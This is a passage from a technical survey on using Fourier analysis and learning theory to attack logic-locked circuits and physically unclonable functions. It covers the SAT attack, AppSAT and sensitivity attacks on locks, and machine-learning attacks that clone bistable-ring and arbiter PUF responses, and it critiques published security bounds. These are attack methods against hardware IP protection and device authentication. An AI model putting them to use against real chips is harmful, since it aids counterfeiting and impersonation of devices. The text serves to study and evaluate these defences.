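where the first sum runs over sets of at most m inputs and the second over larger sets. The first sum is the estimation error, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the discarded weight, which depends only on f and m.

Suppose the chip has 20 inputs and m = 2. There are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 coefficients to estimate. To keep the estimation error below 0.1, it is enough to estimate each coefficient to within √(0.1/211), or 0.022. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of examples that achieves this for all 211 at once with 95% confidence is

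N = (2·211/0.1)·ln(2·211/0.05) ≈ 38,150.

This figure is conservative. Each average has a variance of at most 1/N, so the expected estimation error is below 211/38,150, or about 0.006.

The bound on the discarded weight can be loose too. If f is the majority of three of the 20 inputs, the algorithm discards the coefficient on the triple, which has weight ¼. It keeps ½·x1 + ½·x2 + ½·x3, whose sign is exactly the majority. But if f is the parity of three inputs, the algorithm discards all the weight and its predictions are no better than random guessing. Raising m to 3 fixes this, but the algorithm must then estimate 1,351 coefficients and needs about 294,000 examples.

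### Shallow circuits

The algorithm is useful for functions with low-degree concentration, and Linial and colleagues proved that shallow circuits have it. They considered circuits of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs, which may also use the negation of any input. The *size* M is the number of gates, and the *depth* d is the number of layers. For every t, the squared coefficients on sets of more than t inputs sum to at most

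2M·2^(−t^(1/d)/20).

The proof fixes most of the inputs at random values. A lemma of Håstad shows that one can then usually rewrite the bottom two layers, such as an AND of small ORs, as an OR of small ANDs. The new OR merges with the layer above, so the circuit loses a layer. After several rounds, the function of the remaining free inputs almost always has low degree. This means f has little weight on large sets, because otherwise many of those sets would still contain several free inputs, and the remaining function would have high degree too often.

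If the depth d is fixed and the size is polynomial in n, the terms up to a degree of order (log n)^d hold nearly all the weight. The low-degree algorithm then needs n^(polylog n) examples and steps. This growth is *quasi-polynomial*, faster than any polynomial but far slower than 2^n.

The theorem implies that an attacker can approximate any shallow circuit in quasi-polynomial time, whatever key gates the designer adds to lock it. Shamsi, Pan and Jin conclude in *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking* (2019) that no lock can prevent approximate recovery for large classes of circuits, although a lock can prevent exact recovery.

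A few pairs of chosen queries are also enough to distinguish a shallow circuit from a random function. A circuit of depth d on n inputs has total influence at most of order (log n)^d, so when n is large, flipping one random input seldom changes the output, whereas in a random function it does so half the time.

The theorem's constants make it useless for calculations about a real chip. For 1,000 gates in three layers, the formula guarantees a discarded weight below 0.05 only when t is about 29 million. A chip with fewer inputs than that has no sets that large, so the guarantee is trivial for it. Real circuits may also contain multipliers or long parities, which shallow circuits of moderate size can't compute.

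### How few examples are enough

The 38,000 examples in the 20-input case are used to estimate 211 coefficients accurately, but a yes/no function of degree 2 has at most four nonzero coefficients. The coefficients of any yes/no function of degree d are whole multiples of 2^(1−d), as they are for a decision tree of depth d. For d = 2, the possible values are ½ apart, so an estimate with an error below ¼ identifies the right one.

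With 20 inputs, about 290 random examples are then enough to recover the function exactly, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 inputs, there are 500,501 coefficients, but about 540 examples are still enough, while the original analysis of the low-degree algorithm would require about 168 million.

*Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) proves a similar result for functions whose outputs can be any number between −1 and +1. The coefficients of these functions have no fixed spacing. The method still estimates every coefficient roughly and drops those that look small, and the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality limits how much weight this can lose. The number of examples is log(n/δ) times a factor that depends only on the degree and the allowed error, where δ is the allowed chance of failure.

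Even a method that chooses its queries needs a number of them that grows with log n, where n is the number of input bits. With 1,000 input bits, there are 500,501 parities of at most two bits, and any two of these parities disagree on half of all input settings. A copy can therefore be 90% accurate for only one of them. Each answer gives one bit of information, so finding the right parity takes at least log2(500,501) queries, or 19 after rounding up. In *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials*, Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck (2023) strengthened this argument with random decision trees and showed that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 2^d·log n.

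The upper bound also extends to functions that are only close to low degree, including shallow circuits. For a fixed size, depth and accuracy, the number of examples grows only with log n. The running time doesn't improve in the same way, because the attacker still has to compute an average for every small set of inputs. For 1,000 inputs and degree 10, that is more than 10^23 averages.

### Finding the key and copying the function

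An attacker who has the locked design can use a faster method than one based on the spectrum. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik published this method, the *SAT attack*, in 2015. It uses a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula, to find an input on which two possible keys give different outputs. The attacker queries the chip on this input, discards every key that gives a different output from the chip's, and repeats until all the remaining keys give the same function.

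On ordinary locks, each answer eliminates many keys. In *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, Zhong and Guin (2022) trace the attack on a small circuit with a 3-bit key. The first query eliminates four of the eight keys, and the attack finds the right one after three queries. In their tests, the number of queries grew roughly in proportion to the length of the key.

Designers responded with locks that make each query nearly useless. In *SARLock*, a wrong key changes the output only on the single input equal to that key. Querying an input therefore rules out at most one key, and finding an n-bit key can take 2^n − 1 queries. For a 64-bit key, that many queries would take nearly six million years at 100,000 a second, the rate Sweeney and colleagues consider typical.

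But an attacker who picks any key at random gets a copy that is wrong on at most one input in 2^64, without making any queries. Let h be the circuit with a wrong key. Since f and h differ at only one input, each Fourier coefficient and each influence differs between them by exactly 2^(1−n), or about 10^−19 for n = 64. The product f·h is −1 only at that input, so it has the smallest influences possible for a function that depends on every input. No feasible number of random examples could distinguish f from h.

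An attacker can even copy the function exactly without finding the key, so requiring exponentially many queries to find the key does not protect the function. *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes* (Shamsi, Meade and colleagues, 2019) suggests building several copies of the circuit with different random keys and taking a majority vote. With SARLock, three copies are enough, because no two are wrong on the same input. The resulting circuit has no errors but is larger and slower than the original.

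*Stripped-functionality* locks close this gap. The designer alters the circuit itself so that its output is wrong at one secret input, and adds a unit that inverts the output at whichever input equals the key. A wrong key leaves two errors, one at the secret input and one at the key. Copies with different wrong keys all share the error at the secret input, so a majority vote among them doesn't correct it. Unless the design reveals the secret input, the attacker may have to query nearly all 2^n inputs to find it.

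### Approximate attacks on combined locks

A lock has little commercial value if the chip works almost perfectly without the key. Designers therefore combined one-input locks with ordinary key gates, hoping that wrong keys would cause frequent errors and that an attacker would need exponentially many queries. *AppSAT*, an attack by Shamsi and colleagues, works by exploiting the separability of the two parts.

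AppSAT runs the SAT attack but stops early. In the paper's tests, it paused after every 12 rounds, took a key that agreed with all the answers so far, and compared its outputs with the chip's on 50 random inputs. Any disagreements became further constraints on the key. The attack ended once the measured error stayed below a threshold for several checks in a row. Without the random inputs, the solver can get stuck eliminating the one-input lock's keys one at a time.

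Shamsi and colleagues tried this on 71 standard benchmark circuits with a combined lock. AppSAT found the correct key bits for the ordinary gates in 68 of them and never made more than 1,200 queries. The three failures involved parts of the circuit that rarely affect the output, so the copies were still highly accurate. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) likewise explains that approximate attacks still work against one-input locks because the remaining errors are too rare to matter in normal operation.

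The random checks alone are weak evidence of accuracy. If a key passes 50 random tests, we can be 95% confident only that its error is below about 6%. Shen, Rezaei and Zhou (2017) point out in *A Comparative Investigation of Approximate Attacks on Logic Encryptions* that calculating the exact error takes a great deal of computation. Shamsi and colleagues instead confirmed the ordinary key bits with a separate check of logical equivalence.

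A counting argument shows that approximate recovery never takes many queries if the attacker has the locked design. Suppose the key has 64 bits and the attacker accepts an error of 1%. A key with a larger error agrees with N random examples with probability at most 0.99^N. With about 4,700 examples, the chance that any of the 2^64 keys has a larger error and still agrees with every example is below 5%. The attacker can therefore use any key that fits the examples. This holds for every lock with a 64-bit key, so a designer has to rely on such a key being hard to compute.

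Shamsi and colleagues proposed a lock with an adjustable error rate. If every wrong key fails on a fraction ε of the inputs, the SAT attack needs at least 1/ε queries. At an error rate of one in a million, it needs at least a million queries, and by the counting argument, about 47 million random queries are enough. Collecting those would take about eight minutes at 100,000 queries a second, so the protection again depends on how much work the solver has to do.

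The table compares locks on a circuit with n inputs.

| Lock | Inputs on which a wrong key fails | Queries to find the key | Queries for a close copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key gates | often many | roughly proportional to key length | no more than for the key |
| SARLock | 1 | up to 2^n − 1 | none |
| Stripped functionality, one secret input | 2 | up to about 2^n, if the design reveals nothing | none |
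| One-input lock with ordinary key gates | often many | exponential in n | at most 1,200 in AppSAT's tests |

Whether a close copy is good enough depends on which inputs matter. Some stripped-functionality locks let the designer choose the inputs to protect. If a protected input is the command that starts the device, a copy with an error rate of 2^(−64) over random inputs may be useless.

### Finding a secret input by its sensitivity

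The sensitivity of a stripped circuit at individual inputs can reveal its secret input, but its average influence is no help. Sweeney and colleagues define the sensitivity at x as the share of single-bit flips that change the output. They estimated it for standard benchmark circuits and found it was usually low for functions of many inputs. Inverting the output at one input changes the sensitivity there from s to 1 − s. For example, if five of 100 flips changed the output before, 95 do afterwards.

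The attacker disables the correction unit in the locked design and uses a SAT solver to find the input with the highest sensitivity. The attacker then queries the working chip to check whether the stripped circuit is wrong on that input. If it is, the attacker has found the secret input, which in the simplest of these locks is also the key. Otherwise the solver looks for the next candidate.

How well the attack works depends on the circuit. One benchmark, a multiplier, has high sensitivity even with many inputs, so an altered input would stand out less. A designer can also protect an input whose sensitivity is already near ½, if the circuit has one. Sweeney and colleagues show that this works for certain circuits but don't recommend the resulting lock, because its errors are too rare to be meaningful.

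### How security claims depend on the attacker

Ganji, Amir and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning-based Adversary Modeling for Hardware Systems* that many hardware security claims are wrong or misleading because they leave the attacker's abilities vague. Three choices can change the conclusion.

Hardware researchers usually mean uniform inputs when they write "random", while in learning theory the examples may come from any distribution. For shallow circuits with n inputs and depth d, the method that Ganji and colleagues cite for arbitrary distributions takes time 2^(n − n^Ω(1/d)), a modest saving over trying every input. The low-degree algorithm is much faster but works only for uniform inputs. Ganji and colleagues call it polynomial-time, but Linial and colleagues prove only a quasi-polynomial bound. A proof that a circuit is hard to learn when the algorithm must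 work for every distribution therefore doesn't protect it from an attacker who can feed the chip uniformly random inputs.

A proof about random examples doesn't cover an attacker who can choose queries. Ganji and colleagues argue that chosen queries turn approximate learners into exact ones, which would make security against exact recovery irrelevant. But this can't be true of every lock with a feasible number of queries. If an attacker's copy is wrong at only one of the 2^n inputs, and the attacker has no clue which, finding it takes queries to about half the inputs on average.

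Learning theorists also study *equivalence queries*, in which the learner asks whether its copy is exactly right and receives a counterexample if it isn't. Ganji and colleagues note that random examples can simulate these queries. The simulation is accurate only up to a small error, because a copy that is wrong on a single input would pass any realistic number of random tests.

Some security arguments cover only attackers who output a particular kind of model. For example, one analysis of locked circuits with memory considered a learning algorithm that outputs a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Even if that algorithm fails, one that outputs a different kind of model might succeed. The low-degree algorithm outputs the sign of a polynomial, whatever the chip's internal structure. This copy predicts the chip's behaviour, but a counterfeiter would still have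 to turn it into a practical circuit.

Ganji and colleagues apply the same analysis to identification chips. For chips that combine several simpler ones by XOR, changing these assumptions can reduce the bound on the number of examples from exponential to polynomial.

### Measuring circuits by their spectrum

Little work from 2025 and 2026 measures locked circuits by their influences or spectrum. Attacks still rely mainly on SAT solvers, even where Fourier methods have an advantage. Ahmed and Shamsi (2026), in *On Oracle-Guided Random Circuit Learning via Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, study chips whose outputs are partly random. A wrong output can make the ordinary SAT attack discard the right key, so they use a solver that handles probabilities. Their basic version struggled with circuits of more than a few tens of gates, and they developed faster variants that call the solver less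 often.

Like heavy-coefficient search, the low-degree algorithm tolerates independent errors in the answers without modification. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the sign of the polynomial stays the same, and the attacker needs about 1.6 times as many examples for the same relative accuracy.

The main exception is *Bad Benchmarks and a Fourier-Analytic Framework* by Chhotaray, Labowski and Shrimpton (2026). They call a circuit *unhideable* if an attacker can approximately learn its function from queries alone, and they look for properties that make this possible, such as having few important Fourier coefficients. Black-box Fourier algorithms were often slow and inaccurate on circuits with many inputs, so they wrote versions that read the circuit's design and count the solutions of logical formulas. A designer can run these versions before choosing a lock.

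They found that most circuits in ISCAS'85 and MCNC, two old collections that researchers have long used to test locks, are unhideable. Newer benchmarks were more resistant. The AppSAT experiments used ISCAS and MCNC circuits, so some of the functions AppSAT recovered may have been impossible for any lock to hide.

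## Bistable ring chips: influence without a mathematical model

Unlike a logic lock, which depends on a secret key in the chip's memory, a *physically unclonable function* (PUF) needs no stored key. Its output depends on tiny differences between components that the manufacturer can't control, so two chips with the same design respond differently to the same input. The input bits are called a *challenge*, the output a *response*, and the two together a *challenge-response pair*.

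Ganji, Tajik and colleagues (2019), in *Security of PUFs*, describe how such a chip identifies a device. The verifier first sends the chip many challenges and stores the responses. To check the device later, it sends some of them again and compares the new responses with the stored ones, allowing a few errors because electrical noise and temperature change some responses. This tolerance means that an approximate copy of the chip is enough to impersonate the device. If the verifier sends 100 challenges with one-bit responses and accepts up to ten errors, software that predicts 95% of the responses passes 99% of the time, while random guessing passes with a probability of about 10^−17.

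A chip with 64-bit challenges has 2^64 challenge-response pairs, too many for an attacker to record, so the attacker has to predict new responses from old ones. Ferens, Dushku and Kosta (2025) note in *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)* that attackers can collect pairs by eavesdropping or by querying the chip directly. Eavesdropping gives the attacker random examples if the verifier picks challenges at random, while direct access lets the attacker choose the challenges.

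### A ring with no known equation

An inverter outputs the opposite of its input. A ring with an odd number of inverters oscillates, but a ring with an even number has two stable states, in which the outputs alternate as 1010... or 0101... around the ring. In the *bistable ring PUF*, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011, each stage has two gates that act as inverters, and one challenge bit selects which of them joins the ring. A reset signal forces every output to 0, which is not a stable state. When the signal ends, the ring settles into one of its two stable states, and small differences in the strength and delay of the selected gates determine which one. The response is the output of one stage. A later variant, the *twisted* ring, always uses both gates, and the challenge bit swaps their positions.

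The response of the older arbiter PUF depends on a sum of delays, which attackers had learned to fit. Nobody had an accurate equation for the bistable ring, and its designers claimed that its complex, nonlinear behaviour would resist machine learning.

Yamamoto, Takenaka and colleagues published the first independent test in 2014, in *Security Evaluation of Bistable Ring PUFs on FPGAs*. They built 64-bit rings on four FPGAs (programmable chips) and sent each one 2,048 random challenges, plus every challenge that differed from one of these by a single bit. Flipping one bit left the response unchanged 88% of the time. The average influence was therefore 0.12 and the total influence about 7.7, compared with 32 for a random function. An attacker who knows the response to one challenge can guess the responses to all 64 neighbouring challenges with 88% accuracy.

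Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for groups of bits that push the response towards 1. On one chip, they found several groups of five bits that gave a response of 1 every time when fixed at certain values. On about 33,000 new challenges with these bits fixed, the average share of 1s was only 71%. Some drop was to be expected, since the search had compared about 244 million five-bit patterns.

### Whether some bits must matter more

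In 2016, Ganji, Tajik and colleagues attacked the ring using only general properties of Boolean functions, in *Strong Machine Learning Attack against PUFs with No Mathematical Model*. They first claimed that in all PUFs, some challenge bits must have more influence than others.

Ganji and colleagues start from the fact that a PUF can't be a parity, because an attacker could learn a parity from a few random examples and then predict every response. If we write the response as a polynomial in 0/1 bits modulo 2, its degree must therefore be at least 2. Siegenthaler proved that a function of n bits has degree at most n − k if its output is independent of every group of k input bits. For a PUF, k can thus be at most n − 2, so some group of n − 1 bits gives information about the response. The researchers conclude that the bits can't all have equal influence.

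The last step doesn't follow. Majority on three inputs is not a parity, yet its influences are all ½. Majority is too predictable to be a PUF, but there are also unpredictable counterexamples. One is a function on 64 bits arranged in a circle, where a coin flip sets the response to each pattern and all rotations of a pattern share the same response. By symmetry, every bit has the same influence. An attacker who has seen a million challenge-response pairs knows the responses to at most 64 million of the 2^64 challenges.

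Real rings do have unequal bits, since no two gates are exactly alike. From 30,000 pairs on one 64-bit ring, Ganji and colleagues found seven bits that each made a response of 1 71% to 75% likely when set to 1. (By Parseval's identity, seven bits can't all predict a balanced response so well, so this ring must have favoured 1.)

### Friedgut's theorem and boosting

The rest of the argument uses total influence, which Ganji and colleagues estimated from pairs of challenges that differ in one bit. The table shows their averages over many rings. The third column is explained below.

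| Challenge bits n | Measured total influence | (2/π)·√n | Random function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 1.80 | 4 |
| 16 | 2.64 | 2.55 | 8 |
| 32 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 16 |
| 64 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 32 |

Ganji and colleagues treat these values as a constant that doesn't depend on n, which lets them apply a theorem that Friedgut published in 1998. A function with total influence I agrees, on all but a fraction ε of inputs, with a junta on at most

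K = exp((2 + √(2ε·log2(4I/ε)/I))·I/ε)

variables. This number doesn't depend on n.

The proof keeps only the variables whose influence is above some threshold t. There are at most I/t of these. Sets of more than d variables have a total squared weight of at most I/d, which is small if d is a large multiple of I/ε. If t is exponentially small in d, an inequality about noise implies that sets of at most d variables that include a low-influence variable also have little total weight. Nearly all the weight then lies on sets of the kept variables, but the number of kept variables may be exponential in I/ε.

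If K is constant, an attacker can try every group of K bits and tabulate the responses for each, which takes about n^K steps. Ganji and colleagues need the result to be only a *weak predictor*, one that is right slightly more than half the time. Boosting then turns this into a strong predictor:

1. Train a weak predictor on the known pairs.
2. Give more weight to the pairs it gets wrong, and train another on the reweighted pairs.
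3. Repeat, then let all the predictors vote, with more accurate ones counting more.

If every predictor is right on at least 60% of its weighted pairs, the vote is wrong on at most 36% of the training pairs after 50 rounds and 1.7% after 200.

Ganji and colleagues built 64-bit rings and twisted rings on Altera Cyclone IV FPGAs. They don't say how many chips they used. They trained three kinds of weak predictor on 100 or 1,000 pairs, using standard software on a laptop, and tested them on 30,000 others. One kind was a *decision list*, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. The table shows accuracy before and after 50 rounds of boosting.

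| Weak predictor | Ring, 100 pairs | Ring, 1,000 pairs | Twisted ring, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of some bits | 54.5% → 82.7% | 63.7% → 96.8% | 64.9% → 98.4% |
| Decision tree | 66.8% → 85.6% | 75.7% → 95.0% | 75.6% → 96.0% |
| Decision list | 67.2% → 85.5% | 84.6% → 98.3% | 84.3% → 99.4% |

A copy that is 98.3% accurate would make about two errors in the 100-challenge check and almost always pass. These figures cover only stable responses, because Ganji and colleagues discarded every challenge whose response varied between readings. The ring is probably almost evenly balanced between its two states on unstable challenges, so they may also be harder to predict.

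### Does the theorem explain the result?

Ganji and colleagues call the attack's success interesting because their proof relies on properties known to hold only asymptotically. For a 64-bit chip, the theorem guarantees nothing. With I = 5.17 and ε = ½, which is no better than guessing, K is about 4 × 10^13. The theorem is trivial for every balanced function of 64 bits, because such a function has a total influence of at least 1, and even at that minimum the formula allows more than 1,700 variables.

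Longer challenges don't help, because the total influence grows with challenge length. It roughly quadruples between 4 and 64 bits, as √n does. If this growth continues, K is exponential in √n and exceeds n at every size.

Boosting also requires a predictor that beats guessing on every reweighted set of pairs, while Friedgut's theorem applies only to uniformly random inputs.

An approximate equation for the ring gives a simpler explanation. *Security Evaluation and Enhancement of Bistable Ring PUFs* (Xu, Rührmair and colleagues, 2015) had already shown that machine learning could predict the ring's responses. As *Going Deep* (Khalafalla, Elmohr and Gebotys, 2020) describes the 2015 model, each selected gate pushes the ring towards one of its states with a certain strength, and the sign of the sum is the response. The response is then a weighted majority of the challenge bits, possibly with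 a constant bias.

The measured influences fit this model well. In an unbiased weighted majority with weights w1, ..., wn, flipping bit i changes the output when the sum of the other terms is smaller in absolute value than |wi|. With many bits, this happens with probability about √(2/π)·|wi|/√(Σwj²). If the weights are normally distributed around zero, the influences add up to about (2/π)·√n. The third column of the earlier table lists this total, and every measured value is within 4% of it.

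The weighted-majority model also provides a weak predictor without Friedgut's theorem. Each bit pushes the response in only one direction, so its influence equals the size of its Fourier coefficient, as in a monotone function. With 64 bits and a total influence of 5.17, the average coefficient has a size of 0.08, so some bit predicts the response with at least 54% accuracy. Boosting one-bit predictors produces a weighted vote of bits, the same form as the chip model.

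The fit isn't perfect, however. In their 2020 paper on adversary models, Ganji and colleagues estimated the average response and the single-bit coefficients of these rings and built a weighted majority from them. For 64-bit rings, its accuracy rose only from 92.6% with 1,000 pairs to 93.7% with 10,000. Boosted decision lists had reached 98%, which suggests that real rings also contain interactions between bits. The 2020 paper also reports a test in which 64-bit rings differed from every weighted majority on at least 50% of inputs, which can't be right if a weighted majority predicts 94% of the responses.

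### XOR rings and later redesigns

Xu and colleagues proposed sending the same challenge to several rings and returning the XOR of their responses, which is the product of their outputs in our ±1 notation. Their attack needed 7,200 pairs to exceed 95% accuracy on three 64-bit rings, and it did no better than guessing on four.

Fourier coefficients help explain why four rings are so much harder to predict. An unbiased weighted majority reverses its output when every input flips, so the product of four such outputs doesn't change. The product's coefficients on sets of odd size are therefore all zero, including those on single bits, so no bit alone helps predict it. But the bits still have influence. If each ring has a total influence of 5.17 and the rings vary independently, the product has a total influence of about 16.

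Khalafalla and colleagues measured how often XOR rings responded with 1 when a given bit was fixed, and called this frequency the bit's influence. It never exceeded 59%, so they concluded that no individual bit was influential. But this frequency only measures the response's correlation with a single bit. For a parity of several bits, it would be exactly 50%, even though each of those bits has influence 1 in the standard sense.

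They then broke the four-ring design with 12-layer neural networks, using three boards and challenges of 64, 128 and 256 bits. For 64-bit challenges, training on 10,000 pairs gave 98.1% accuracy. For the longer ones, 20,000 pairs gave over 96% and a million gave over 99%. Four twisted rings needed more data, but a million pairs gave almost 99%. Single-layer networks mostly scored between 55% and 62%. As before, the data excluded challenges on which the rings failed to settle, 14% to 31% of the total.

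Khalafalla and colleagues also tried disguising the challenge before it reached the rings. One version inverted a fixed, secret subset of the bits, and the networks still reached 99.1% accuracy. Inverting inputs changes only the signs of Fourier coefficients, so it leaves every influence unchanged and makes the function no harder to learn by Fourier methods.

Another version used each of many pairs of challenge bits to select one of four secret bits, two 0s and two 1s, and sent the selected bit to the rings. The networks' accuracy was only 58% with 20,000 challenge-response pairs, but it rose to 76.5% with 50,000 and 82% with 100,000. Two 0s and two 1s can be arranged in only six ways. Four of these arrangements copy or invert one of the two challenge bits, and the other two give their XOR or its inverse. On average, therefore, two thirds of the bits that reach the rings are single challenge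 bits, possibly inverted.

The lack of an exact equation now does little to protect PUFs in general. Ferens and colleagues reviewed 222 papers published from 2013 to 2024 and found that 53% of modelling attempts treated the chip as a black box. These attempts usually need more challenge-response pairs than attempts that start from a good equation.

In 2024, Han proposed another modification of the ring, using chains of small rings in which each ring's output alters the next one's challenge, with further XOR gates before and after the chains. An attack trained on up to 10,000 pairs stayed at about 50% accuracy. Han says a prediction counts as correct only if all 32 response bits match, but random guessing would then succeed about once in four billion attempts, so the 50% presumably refers to single bits. The attack was linear, so it couldn't represent an XOR of several rings. Han acknowledges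 that the design still needs testing against stronger attacks.

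## Arbiter chips: from noise sensitivity to the number of queries

The *arbiter PUF* is older than the bistable ring and, unlike it, has an equation that accurately describes its behavior. We can use that equation to prove how much of the chip's Fourier weight lies on small sets of inputs, and therefore how many random examples the low-degree algorithm needs.

### A race between two signals

An arbiter PUF sends a pulse down two paths of nominally equal length and reports which copy arrives first. The paths run through n stages. At stage i, the challenge bit ci makes the two signals either continue straight (+1) or swap paths (−1), and manufacturing variation delays one slightly more than the other. If Di is the lead of the upper signal after stage i, then

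Di = ci·D(i−1) + a small delay that depends on ci,

because a swap turns a lead into a lag. A lead from an early stage changes sign at every later swap, so its effect on the result depends on the product of all the later challenge bits. Let ti be the product of challenge bit i and all the bits after it. In the standard model, which Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, also use, the response is the sign of a weighted sum of t1, ..., tn. The weights combine the delays of neighbouring stages, and a full version adds a constant. The chip is therefore a halfspace, or weighted vote, in the transformed bits.

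The challenge and the transformed bits determine each other, and every parity of one is a parity of the other. The transformation therefore moves the Fourier coefficients to different sets without changing their magnitudes, but it changes degrees and influences. For a 64-stage chip with normally distributed weights, flipping one transformed bit changes the response about 8% of the time, and the total influence of the transformed bits is about 5, as for a bistable ring. Flipping the last challenge bit reverses all 64 transformed bits and changes the response 92% of the time. The total influence of the challenge bits is 32, the same as for a random function. An auditor who measured influence on the raw challenge would think that this easily learned chip was unpredictable.

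The low-degree algorithm needs the transformed bits for the same reason. Heavy-coefficient search works with either version, because it looks for large coefficients on sets of any size.

A single chain is easy to learn, so designers XOR k of them, as they did with bistable rings. The response is then the product of k weighted votes.

### From noise to degree

Suppose we flip each transformed bit independently with probability η. Peres proved in 2004 that the response of a single vote changes with probability at most of order √η, regardless of the number of inputs or their weights.

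If 1/η is a whole number B, a short argument gives √η itself as the bound. We assign each input at random to one of B blocks, then flip every input in one randomly chosen block. Each input flips independently with probability 1/B, as the definition of noise sensitivity requires. We can treat each block as a single switch that reverses all its inputs. The response is then a weighted vote of the B switches, and the probability that it changes is the average influence of a switch. In a weighted vote, each switch's influence equals the absolute value of its single-input coefficient. The squares of these B coefficients sum to at most 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their absolute values sum to at most √B. The average influence is therefore at most 1/√B, which is √η. At 1% noise the bound is 10%, and the actual noise sensitivity for many normally distributed weights is 6.4%.

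The product of k votes can change only if at least one of them changes, so the noise sensitivity of the XOR is at most k√η, even if the chains are correlated.

The next step uses the Fourier formula for noise sensitivity,

½·Σ (1 − (1−2η)^|S|)·f̂(S)².

No term is negative. If we choose η = 1/(2m), then for any set of more than m inputs, (1 − 1/m)^|S| is below 1/e. Such a set contributes at least ½(1 − 1/e), or 0.316, of its squared coefficient. The total weight on sets of more than m inputs is therefore at most

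k·√(1/(2m)) / 0.316 ≈ 2.24·k/√m.

This is at most ε when m is about 5k²/ε². The low-degree algorithm can then learn the chip from n^(O(k²/ε²)) random examples, which is polynomial in n if the number of chains and the allowed error are fixed.

In *Where Quantum Fourier Sampling Stops Short*, Friedewald, Shiri Sichani and Shyu (2026) give a version of this proof and warn against the shortcut of approximating each vote by a low-degree polynomial and multiplying the polynomials together. Controlling the error in the product would require clipping each polynomial to the range from −1 to +1, and clipping creates new high-degree terms.

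The argument extends to other ways of combining chains. In a *multiplexer PUF*, s chains select which of 2^s other chains supplies the response. *Learnability of Multiplexer PUF and S_N-PUF* (Chatterjee, Mukhopadhyay and Hazra, 2021) proves that the noise sensitivity is at most of order 2^s·√η for the multiplexer PUF and N√η for another design, the S_N-PUF. Since both designs are functions of weighted votes, the Fourier step gives degrees of order 4^s/ε² for the multiplexer PUF and N²/ε² for the S_N-PUF.

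For the multiplexer, this bound also counts changes in chains that the selectors didn't choose. If the chains vary independently, the response changes at an average rate of at most (s+1)·√η, which counts only the selectors and the selected chain. With three selectors and eight other chains, this reduces the count from 11 chains to four.

### The Fourier attack on noisy chips

*Noise-Tolerant Machine Learning Attacks against Physically Unclonable Functions* (Ganji, Tajik and Seifert, 2017) introduced an attack based on Fourier analysis and proved that learning algorithms with guarantees still work on arbiter, ring-oscillator and bistable ring PUFs when responses are noisy. The 2018 version, *A Fourier Analysis Based Attack against Physically Unclonable Functions*, suggests that such attacks can also provide better measures of a chip's security.

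The effect of noise depends on where it enters. If random errors reverse 5% of the responses, every coefficient shrinks by 10%. *Attribute noise*, which acts as if some input bits had flipped, shrinks coefficients on large sets more. At a flip rate of 5%, coefficients on single inputs shrink by 10% and those on sets of nine inputs by 61%. A single chain stays easy to learn because most of its weight is on single inputs, but an XOR of several chains loses more weight because more of it is on large sets.

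Ganji, Tajik and colleagues (2019), in *Rock’n’roll PUFs*, ran the low-degree algorithm on 64-stage arbiter chains they built on an FPGA. They measured each response 19 times and discarded challenges with unstable responses. The algorithm correctly predicted 94% of 100,000 other responses from 125 challenge-response pairs, and about 80% from 100 pairs.

The 94% is surprisingly high. With normally distributed weights, estimating the single-input coefficients from 125 pairs would give a copy that is only about 77% accurate. A test for juntas in the same study found just four influential stages among the 64, which may explain the difference, since this chip may have been much easier to learn than an ideal one.

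The algorithm also predicted 88% of the responses from an XOR of four chains, 84% for six and 77% for twelve. We can conclude little about ordinary XOR designs from these results, because the chains were correlated, as Ganji and colleagues pointed out in 2020. In the extreme case, the outputs of four identical chains multiply to +1 on every challenge, so the response is trivial to predict.

The 2019 study was mainly about defense. The chip changed some of its stages between rounds of authentication and revealed only 100 pairs per round. This reduced the algorithm's accuracy on a single chain to about 65%. When Ganji and colleagues combined twelve chains with an OR of ANDs instead of an XOR, accuracy fell to 53% after four rounds. But these figures are for one algorithm, and a method that models the reconfiguration might do better.

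### Measuring a chip before anyone attacks it

Ganji, Forte and Seifert released PUFmeter in 2019 to help designers estimate how well a PUF would resist such attacks. Friedewald and colleagues describe it as using noise sensitivity and *property testing*. A property tester, such as the three-query test for parities, uses a limited number of responses to decide whether a function has some property or is far from every function that has it. For PUFs, useful properties to test are those that make a chip easy to learn, such as being close to a junta or a halfspace.

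Graebnitz (2018), in *Property Testing of Physically Unclonable Functions*, proposes a simpler measure, the total squared weight on single inputs. For an unbiased vote in which no input dominates, this *degree-one weight* is close to 2/π (about 0.64). Conversely, if a function has a degree-one weight near 2/π and no large single-input coefficient, it must be close to a halfspace. One estimation method in the thesis needs a number of queries that doesn't depend on the number of challenge bits.

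A chip with a high degree-one weight is predictable, but one with a low weight isn't necessarily secure. The product of two unbiased votes has a degree-one weight of zero, as does the XOR of four unbiased rings, yet attackers can easily learn XORs of two arbiter chains.

### What the bound gives for 64 stages

Ganji and colleagues (2020) give 2.32·k²/ε² as the degree needed for an XOR of k chains with error ε. For a single 64-stage chain and an error of 0.1, this is 232, but a function of 64 inputs has degree at most 64. The theorem they cite squares the 2.32, which raises the constant to about 5.4 and the degree to about 540. They also assume that ε is at most 1/k². For four chains, that limits the error to 0.0625, at which the degree is about 9,500 even with the smaller constant.

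With the constant of 5 derived above and an error of 0.1, the bound gives no information about a single chain shorter than 500 stages or an XOR of four chains shorter than 8,000. As with the theorem on shallow circuits, it still holds for shorter chips, including those with 64 stages, but only because the sets of up to m inputs then include all 2^n sets. The theorem describes what happens when the number of chains and the error stay fixed and n grows, so that these sets eventually become a vanishing share of the total.

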